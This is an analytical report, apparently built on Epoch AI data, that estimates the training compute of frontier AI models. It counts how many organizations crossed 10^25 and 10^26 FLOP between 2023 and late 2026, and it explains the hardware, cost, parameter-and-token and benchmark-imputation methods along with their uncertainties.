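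The estimate is plausible if the chip count is about right. Cottier and colleagues put a TPU v4 at 28% of the speed of an H100, or about 277 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilization, 57,000 TPU v4s would need 92 days to reach 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about as long as OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. They would pass 10^25 in 18 days, so it is more certain that Google passed that threshold than that OpenAI did, even though Google's exact compute is at least as uncertain.

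In 2024, Epoch AI also checked both estimates against the long-run growth of training compute. If compute had grown four to five times a year from GPT-3, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 by December. Both estimates fit these ranges, but the growth rates came from data that included these two models. Growth rates from before GPT-3 range from three to seven times a year. At those rates, the largest model of December 2023 could have used from about 1.4 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

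### Estimating compute from cost

The French start-up Mistral AI released its model Mistral Large in February 2024. Epoch AI estimated its compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from what the training had cost and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider. The formula is:

Training compute ≈ (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Dividing the cost by the price per chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts them to chip-seconds. The remaining steps are the same as in the hardware estimate, but the price is an additional source of error.

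That error can be large enough to change whether a model counts. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 for an hour on an H100. At 40% utilization, a company spending $20 million on training would get 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at the lower price and 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold, at the higher one.

The compute estimate also depends on what the cost covers. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2, because of experiments and failed attempts. If Mistral AI's cost included such work, its final run may have used only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For a company that owns its chips, an estimate based on rental prices would be too low, because renting costs about twice as much as owning. The same researchers estimate that Google, which designs its own chips, spent about $30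 million on the final run for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, while GPT-4 cost $40 million and used less than half as much compute.

OPT-175B provides a rough test of the method, because Meta reported both its hardware use and its cost, about $2 million. Cottier and colleagues calculated a cost of $1.5 million from the chip-hours and rental prices. Estimating the compute from Meta's reported cost at those prices would therefore have given a figure about a third too high. If the estimate for Mistral Large were too high by the same proportion, the model would fall below 10^25 FLOP. Mistral AI's first crossing would still be in 2024, because Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, released that July.

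### Inflection-2

*Inflection-2*, Inflection AI's announcement of 22 November 2023, states that the company trained the model on 5,000 H100s for about 10^25 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers for part of the work. Inflection AI had a commercial reason to publish the compute figure, because it needed one to support its advertising claim that Inflection-2 was the best model in the world "for its compute class".

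The announcement does not give the training time, but it can be calculated from the hardware estimate. Patel and Nishball reported that laboratories were getting up to 35% utilization from H100s with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days, a plausible length for a training run, though it would take longer if Inflection AI did much of the work in 16-bit.

Inflection AI rounded its compute figure for Inflection-2 to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the true number could be 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI records it as 1.0 × 10^25 and includes models with "at least" that much, so Inflection-2 qualifies.

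The company's next model makes this a little more doubtful. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5, from March 2024, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's staff instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 and they assumed that it took at least as much compute. If Inflection-2.5 did take at least 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 40% is accurate, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25. But Inflection AI may have known nothing about GPT-4 beyond what was in the leak.

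### The count for 2023

These are the first crossings of 10^25 FLOP in 2023:

| Organization | Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 15 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware estimate, mostly from leaked inputs |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 22 November 2023 | About 1.0 × 10^25 | Stated by the developer |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware guesses and benchmark scores |

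The cumulative count of organizations rose from zero at the end of 2022 to three at the end of 2023, and the active count for 2023 was also three. The number of models was four because OpenAI also released GPT-4 Turbo in November, trained with an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 (Cottier et al.), so a count based on the end of training rather than publication would put the first crossing of 10^25 FLOP in 2022. The gap between the two dates was shorter for Inflection-2, which Inflection AI announced once training was complete and before adding it to its chatbot, Pi.

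Google may have crossed the threshold earlier in 2023 than the table shows. Inflection AI placed PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from that spring, in the same compute class as Inflection-2. "Class" is a loose term, and Epoch AI does not list PaLM 2 Large above 10^25 FLOP, but Google counts toward the 2023 total either way. Inflection AI's inclusion is less certain because its compute figure is rounded. If Inflection-2 was slightly below the threshold, the count at the end of 2023 is two, and neither of those organizations disclosed its compute.

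## 2024 to mid-2025: twelve organizations above 10^25 FLOP

Eight more organizations trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and another followed in the first half of 2025. With the three from 2023, that makes twelve: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI had listed 33 models above the threshold by June 2025, and grouping them by developer gives this count.

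Meta, Nvidia, Inflection AI and Huawei have solid figures because they published their training compute or the numbers needed to calculate it. The estimates for the other eight organizations depend on leaks, company remarks, costs, test scores or secondhand reports, and a few are so weak that the organization may not belong in the count.

### Where Epoch AI looked

Epoch AI searched most thoroughly among the seven companies known to have enough chips, and relied mainly on test scores for everyone else. It checked common language-model tests, such as MMLU (general knowledge), MATH and GPQA (graduate-level science), and two public leaderboards, Chatbot Arena and HELM, for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the three models that first crossed the threshold in 2023.

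They searched for Chinese models separately, on the leaderboards CompassRank and CompassArena, with a slightly lower performance cutoff. They examined every model there that beat models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3-70B and Yi Lightning, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI. They also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

Models that met the standard were only candidates, and the staff then had to estimate the compute used to train them. They counted each base model once and found no audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

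Six of the seven companies with enough chips are on the list. The exception is Microsoft, whose own models were small. Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4, from December 2024, took 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The other half of the list (Anthropic, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Huawei and Aramco) comes from the less thorough part of the search, which was the most likely to miss organizations.

Aramco's model, Metabrain, also shows the limits of searching leaderboards. *Compute-intensive models* lists it as unreleased, so nobody could have found it on a public leaderboard or Hugging Face. It was presumably already in the wider database.

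Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it believed to be below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out. Some had compute estimates with a margin of error that reached the threshold. Others had no estimate, but ranked high and came from developers with plenty of chips. Any of the 22 that did exceed the threshold would raise the number of organizations only if its developer was not already among the twelve.

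### From 33 models to twelve organizations

The table gives each organization's first model above 10^25 FLOP. The precision labels come from the list of 33 models. The dates come from *Compute-intensive models*, except Huawei's.

| Organization | First model above 10^25 | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 15 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 22 November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High |
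| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 (0116) | 17 January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | High |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low |
| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain | 4 March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 14 June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | High |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High |
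| xAI | Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 28 October 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | High |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | By June 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | High |

Huawei's model was not yet in *Compute-intensive models* in March 2025, so its first crossing counts toward 2025 here.

| Period | New organizations | Cumulative count | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
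| 2024 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| January to June 2025 | 1 | 12 | 5 |

A year after GPT-4's release, seven organizations had trained models above 10^25 FLOP. During 2024, Epoch AI identified an average of roughly two new models a month above this threshold, while a new organization crossed it about every six weeks.

Every organization that had crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 released at least one listed model that year, including Inflection AI, which released Inflection-2.5 in March. In the first half of 2025, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Huawei released one. Six months is a short period, and some of the other seven may have released large models without giving details. But the same thing happened at 10^23 FLOP in 2022, when most of the organizations that had first crossed that threshold in 2021 had no new model on record.

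### Estimates from parameters and tokens

Five of the first crossings after 2023 have direct estimates. Their inputs, recorded in *Compute-intensive models*, vary a lot in quality.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | Inputs in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | None |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | None |
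| Doubao-pro | 500 billion | 8.35 trillion | 2.5 × 10^25 | Both |
| GLM-4 (0116) | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters |
| Metabrain | 250 billion | 7 trillion | 1.05 × 10^25 | Tokens |

Meta also stated the total training compute for Llama 3.1-405B in its paper. Nvidia left out the training time for Nemotron-4 but reported using up to 6,144 H100s at 41 to 42% utilization. At that rate, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 84 days, which is a normal length for a large training run.

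The figures for Doubao-pro come from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors. According to the post, ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of training data and used only about 10% of it. Epoch AI converted those 50 terabytes into 8.35 trillion tokens. If ByteDance had used 4%, the estimate would fall to 10^25 FLOP. The post also described the 500-billion-parameter model as still in training, so it may not be the model that ByteDance sold as Doubao-pro.

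Zhipu AI said it trained the GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but never gave their size. The figure of 200 billion parameters is an outside guess with no source. Zhipu AI's previous large model had 130 billion parameters, and training GLM-4 at that size would have taken 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-4 would need at least 167 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

The list labels both models "High-precision", which is hard to defend. *Compute-intensive models* labels GLM-4 only "Likely" (within a factor of 10) and Doubao-pro "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). Epoch AI bases those labels on the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model with well-known compute can still get a poor label. For these two models, though, the compute figure is the product of an uncertain parameter count and dataset size, so it is uncertain too.

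Aramco's entry is the strangest. It relies on a trade-press article that reported the company had trained Metabrain on "seven trillion data points" and mentioned 90 years of company history. Epoch AI's staff treated each data point as a token. If the data points were something else, such as sensor readings, the compute estimate could be far off, and even a 5% overcount would put the model below the threshold. At 40% utilization, the estimate implies about 7.4 million H100-hours, slightly more than the 7.0 million Meta reported for Llama 3.1-70B. That would be a remarkable amount for an oil company's first published model, though Aramco could afford it.

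### Estimates from company remarks and costs

xAI published neither parameters nor tokens for Grok-2. It did say that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4, and that its successor, Grok-3, took around 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch AI's staff worked from these statements and an estimate for Grok-3, which they based on the size of xAI's cluster. Epoch AI has since lowered the Grok-3 figure from 4.6 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing the new figure by 15 gives 2.3 × 10^25 for Grok-2, so xAI is still comfortably over.

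The date may be too late. xAI released Grok-1.5 in March 2024, and *Compute-intensive models* puts its training compute at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure is only the geometric mean of the estimates for Grok-1 and Grok-2, so Grok-1.5 could easily have crossed 10^25 first.

Epoch AI's staff based their estimate for Mistral Large on a report that Mistral AI had spent *less than* 20 million euros. They assumed the full 20 million, a price of 1.9 euros an hour for each H100, and 30% utilization, which gives 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same price and utilization, spending under 17.8 million euros would put the model below the threshold.

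Mistral Large 2 is the company's second candidate for crossing the threshold, but the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP looks high. By the direct estimate, a dense model with its 123 billion parameters would need about 29 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1-405B. If it was trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as Meta's model, it would have used 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral AI probably crossed the threshold in 2024, but not by much.

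### Why DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing

Two of China's strongest developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list because their known models took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), from a firm that tests models, ranks DeepSeek's R1 first among Chinese models and credits the two companies with most of the progress at the Chinese frontier.

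DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much as V3. DeepSeek also reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100. *Compute-intensive models* converts that to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilization and 7.6 × 10^24 at 50%, both below the 10^25 threshold. Training V3 further to make R1 added only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

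Alibaba came closer with Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model with 72.7 billion parameters, which it trained on 18 trillion tokens using 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 5 trillion tokens would have put the model above the threshold. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion parameters per token. Epoch AI estimates that training it took less compute, 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

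The evidence for leaving out DeepSeek is strong because two methods agree, and both use DeepSeek's own numbers. The evidence for leaving out Alibaba is weaker because the company also sells models that can't be downloaded, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Max from January 2025, has no compute estimate in Epoch AI's data.

### Benchmark imputation

For models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, outsiders had neither the parameters and tokens nor reliable hardware details. Epoch AI's staff estimated their compute from test scores instead, in four steps:

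1. Collect scores on many tests, both for models with known training compute and for the models to be estimated.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute to the models with known compute.
3. Find the point on the curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Repeat for every test and take the median.

The curve is S-shaped because scores level off as they approach 100%, and this makes some scores much more informative than others. Suppose that the curve for a test is:

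Score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log10(compute) − 24.5)))

On this invented curve, a score of 68% corresponds to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and one more percentage point raises the estimate by 7%. At 95%, the estimate is 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and one more point raises it by 43%. Scores on a test that the best models have nearly mastered are therefore weak evidence of how much compute those models used. Taking the median across tests limits the error from any one of them.

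To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the removed models' compute as if it were unknown. It removed most models one at a time, but also tried removing the three Llama 3 models together.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
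| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family removed) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family removed) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B (family removed) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

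The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is decent for a method that uses no information about how a model was built, but errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold and change the count. The method placed Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B above 10^25 FLOP, although both were below it. Counting by test scores alone would have added Alibaba as a thirteenth organization.

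DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error in the table because it was unusually efficient. The curve gives the typical compute behind each score, so when better data or a better design raises a model's score, the method counts the whole improvement as extra compute. DeepSeek-V3 shows this even more clearly, scoring 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, against 129 for Llama 3.1-405B. That score implies more compute than the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used for Llama, but DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much.

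Since training methods improve every year, this bias grows with the time gap between the models being estimated and the ones used to fit the curves. Epoch AI tried to limit it by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also chose not to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because that model came out later than the rest and the estimate would probably have been too high.

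Imputation can also underestimate compute. It gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, about a sixth of Epoch AI's later figure of 3.8 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 scored only moderately better than much smaller models, so its scores gave little indication of its size.

Reasoning models are a worse problem for the method, and Epoch AI did not use it for them. Developers train these models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the improvement in their scores comes from compute used on each answer, which is not training compute. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.7 on the same index, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 137.6, with about a hundredth of the estimated training compute.

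Scores have also become less closely related to compute for other reasons. According to Epoch AI, pre-training (the initial stage, in which a language model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act. Developers have since relied more on later stages of training and on distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model can score well even if its developer used little compute to train it.

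Anthropic's first crossing depends more on imputation than any other organization's. Dividing the estimate for Claude 3 Opus by the average error of 2.2 gives 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, though Epoch AI also describes the model's compute as similar to GPT-4's. Anthropic indicated that a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI's staff converted to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above the threshold, so Anthropic belongs in the count by June 2025 even if Claude 3 Opus was below it.

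A later Epoch AI table, covering models up to June 2026, gives no compute figures for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The estimates may still stand. The table is about benchmark performance, and Epoch AI advises excluding imputed compute figures from any analysis that compares benchmarks with compute, because the comparison would be circular.

Zhipu AI's inclusion is less certain. If GLM-4 was below 10^25 FLOP, the company's place depends on GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024, whose estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is based only on imputation. A year later, Zhipu AI released GLM-4.5 with enough detail for a "Confident" estimate of 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. The company may have moved to a more efficient design in between, or it may never have used 10^25 FLOP on a model in 2024.

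### Unfinished models and models without a figure

Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch AI listed it at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The entry is labeled "High-precision", but the figure is preliminary, and a company can stop a training run early. Excluding Behemoth because it was unfinished reduces the list to 32.

Three of the eight entries without a compute figure are video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI's staff compared these three with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the videos from Sora and Veo 2, and both developers had a great deal of computing power, so the staff concluded that these models had probably used more.

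This is weak evidence, because better methods can improve quality too, not just more compute. In mid-2025 the image generator Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards, even though Epoch AI thought its developer probably lacked the resources for 10^25 FLOP.

This reasoning could affect the number of organizations only through two video models that Epoch AI left off the list, Kling from the Chinese company Kuaishou and Seedance from ByteDance. Both also perform very well, but the staff judged from their performance and the available chips that they were probably below 10^25 FLOP. They are the only two of the 22 uncertain models that Epoch AI names in its explanation. Including Kling would add Kuaishou to the count, but ByteDance already counts because of Doubao-pro.

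The remaining five entries without a figure are language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of them, o1 and o3, may not count as separate models under the list's criteria. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that was GPT-4o itself, they are further-trained versions of a model already on the list, and the model count is too high.

### Moving the threshold

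Nothing special happens to a model at 10^25 FLOP, so it is worth checking how much the count depends on that exact number. This table recalculates it from the estimates on Epoch AI's list:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Organizations | Dropping out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 12 | – |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 9 | Inflection AI, Huawei, Aramco |
| 2.0 × 10^25 | 8 | Nvidia |
| 3.0 × 10^25 | 6 | Mistral AI, ByteDance |
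| 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 | Zhipu AI |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP removes a third of the organizations, most of which drop out by 1.2 × 10^25. The number of models with a compute figure falls by a similar share, from 25 to 16. At 5 × 10^25, Meta counts only if the unfinished Behemoth is included.

Doubling the threshold has the same effect as halving every estimate, and an error of that size is quite possible for an imputed figure. But three of the four organizations that drop out (Inflection AI, Huawei and Nvidia) have some of the best evidence on the list, and Nvidia's estimate is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of nearly two. Mistral AI, ByteDance and Zhipu AI stay on the list with much weaker evidence, and Mistral AI would drop out too if it trained Mistral Large 2 on a more typical number of tokens.

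Lowering the threshold has a larger effect. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP, *Compute-intensive models* would add at least four organizations: the start-up Reka AI, Alibaba, China Telecom and Amazon. 01.AI would probably be a fifth, because of Yi Lightning. DeepSeek might also qualify, depending on the estimate for R1, which was 5.2 × 10^24 in March 2025 and 3.5 × 10^24 in Epoch AI's later data. Lowering the threshold from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 therefore raises the count from 8 to at least 16.

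Some of these organizations have models with estimates close to 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for Reka AI's largest model, Reka Core, is 8.4 × 10^24. It assumes two months of training on 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s at 50% utilization, and eleven more days would have been enough to reach the threshold. The estimate for Amazon's Nova Pro, 6.0 × 10^24, is even rougher. Epoch AI's staff inferred it partly from how fast the model produces text compared with a Llama model of known size.

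The timing of the increase depends much less on the threshold. Two organizations, OpenAI and Google, had trained a model above 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023. Six more did so between June and October 2024: Anthropic (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Meta, Mistral AI, xAI, Zhipu AI and ByteDance. The total was eight at the end of 2024, and no organization was added in the first half of 2025.

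## Mid-2025 to December 2026: new entrants and the count above 10^26 FLOP

By December 2026, at least two organizations had very probably trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and as many as five may have. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI and OpenAI both crossed that threshold in February 2025. It is less certain that Google, Anthropic and Meta crossed it. Twelve organizations had crossed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and Microsoft probably joined them by December 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek are too close to 10^25 FLOP to determine whether they crossed it.

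Anthropic's place in the count became harder to judge on 4 December 2026, when two of its co-founders said that most of the models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models used more, which is also a reason to be careful with guesses about other secretive developers.

### New organizations above 10^25

Microsoft, which had no model on the June 2025 list, released the language model MAI-1-preview in August 2025. It trained the model on about 15,000 H100s but did not say for how long. At 40% utilization, that many chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 20 days and 4.6 × 10^25 in 90 days, about as long as OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. The model is probably above 10^25 FLOP, unless Microsoft used the whole cluster only briefly. It entered the public leaderboard LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) outside the top ten, so a search for high scores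 could easily have missed it.

Alibaba's best candidate is Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens and said it has more than a trillion parameters, but not how many it uses for each token. If that number is at least 46 billion, or 4.6% of a trillion, the model passes 10^25 FLOP. Two other Qwen3 models use 3.75% (Qwen3-Next) and 9.4% (Qwen3-235B-A22B) of their parameters. The same shares of a trillion would put Qwen3-Max at 0.8 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively.

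Developers published both numbers for several other strong Chinese models, all of which fall below the threshold. The compute figures in this table are estimates calculated directly from those published numbers. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-4.5 matches the one here.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Calculated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
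| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 37 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Ling-1T | Ant Group | October 2025 | About 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
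| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 49 billion | Over 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |

All seven are mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, for example, uses only about 3% of its trillion parameters for each token.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to 10^25 FLOP that whether it counts depends on how its training compute is calculated. It would pass the threshold at 34 trillion tokens. The calculation also excludes the later stages of training, which added about 6 × 10^23 FLOP when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1. Adding the same amount would bring V4-Pro almost exactly to the threshold.

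GLM-5 casts some doubt on the earlier count of twelve organizations. That count includes Zhipu AI because of two 2024 models with doubtful compute estimates, yet GLM-5, the company's flagship two years later, is a third below the same threshold. If the 2024 estimates are wrong, Zhipu AI may never have crossed it.

The cumulative count at 10^25 FLOP is thirteen with Microsoft, or fifteen with Alibaba and DeepSeek as well. Either figure could be too low, because the table stops in April 2026 and covers only developers that published both parameter and token counts. The downloadable files for Mistral AI's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, both from late 2026, show the models' size but not the number of training tokens. Mistral AI is already included in the count, but Amazon would join it only if Ergo's training reached 10^25 FLOP, for example with about 83 billion parameters used per token and 20 trillion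 training tokens.

### xAI and Grok-3

Grok-3, which xAI released on 17 February 2025, was the first model on record above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI based its original estimate on the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. It later lowered the estimate to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Two rough checks support placing Grok-3 above 10^26 FLOP. First, xAI's cluster in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and reach 3.5 × 10^26 in 102 days, and xAI had the cluster for longer than that before the release. Second, xAI said Grok-3 used more than about 15 times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok-3 took at least 3 × 10^26. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, 8.2 × 10^24, gives 1.2 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

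These checks are not fully independent, since both rely on xAI's own statements and the GPT-4 figure relies on a leak. But all of them would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for Grok-3 to fall below the threshold.

xAI's next major model, Grok 4, followed in July 2025. The company said that it had scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, after the initial stage) until it used about as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI put the total at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 and its successors belong in a count of models, but they cannot add to the number of organizations.

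### OpenAI and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok-3. Epoch AI raised its estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute sixfold, from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The revision puts OpenAI above the 10^26 threshold, so it needs some support from other sources.

OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company by then, wrote that each half-step in the version number had meant roughly ten times more pre-training compute. Ten times GPT-4's estimated compute is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. However, Karpathy's ratio is a rule of thumb, and applying it to the low end of the range for GPT-4 gives 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

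Better evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's own code, against 0.904 for GPT-4o, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site 机器之心 (Synced). The reasoning model o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, at 0.902, but scored higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 149 against 137.

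A very large pre-training run with little reinforcement learning afterwards would be expected to produce this pattern. Better data or a better design could also have lowered the loss, so the number does not prove that GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 FLOP. Together with the price, though, it makes 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP look much too low.

The same figures suggest that OpenAI did build o1 on GPT-4o, because the two have almost the same loss. If so, the list of 33 models counts one base model twice.

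OpenAI's loss has since fallen a long way, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model it had not released by November 2026. Judging by Anthropic's experience, this decline probably did not come from a series of ever larger training runs.

### Google and Meta

Google has plausibly trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but no compute figure supports this. Based on the models' performance and Google DeepMind's hardware, Epoch AI concluded only that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

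Gemini 1.0 Ultra took an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, so Google needed only to double that in the following three years to reach 10^26. On the earlier assumptions about speed and utilization, the 57,000 chips that Epoch AI guessed were used for Ultra would have reached 10^26 in about six months, and Google now has newer, faster chips. But Google could have kept improving its models for some time without using more compute than Ultra took. It said that Gemini 1.5 Pro matched Ultra while using less compute, and the imputed figure for 1.5 Pro is only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

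Much is known about Meta's unfinished model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but very little about any later Meta model. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token, and Meta planned to train it on at least 30 trillion tokens, which gives the listed 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta postponed its release in 2025. Meta also said it was training Behemoth on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations a second each. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 93 days. Meta has therefore had the means to cross the threshold at any time since, but this does not show that it did.

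The high count below excludes Microsoft and ByteDance. Both have large clusters, so the same reasoning would include them, but neither has a known model within a factor of two of 10^26 FLOP, as Behemoth and Gemini 1.0 Ultra are.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's disclosure came out of a debate about how to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit.

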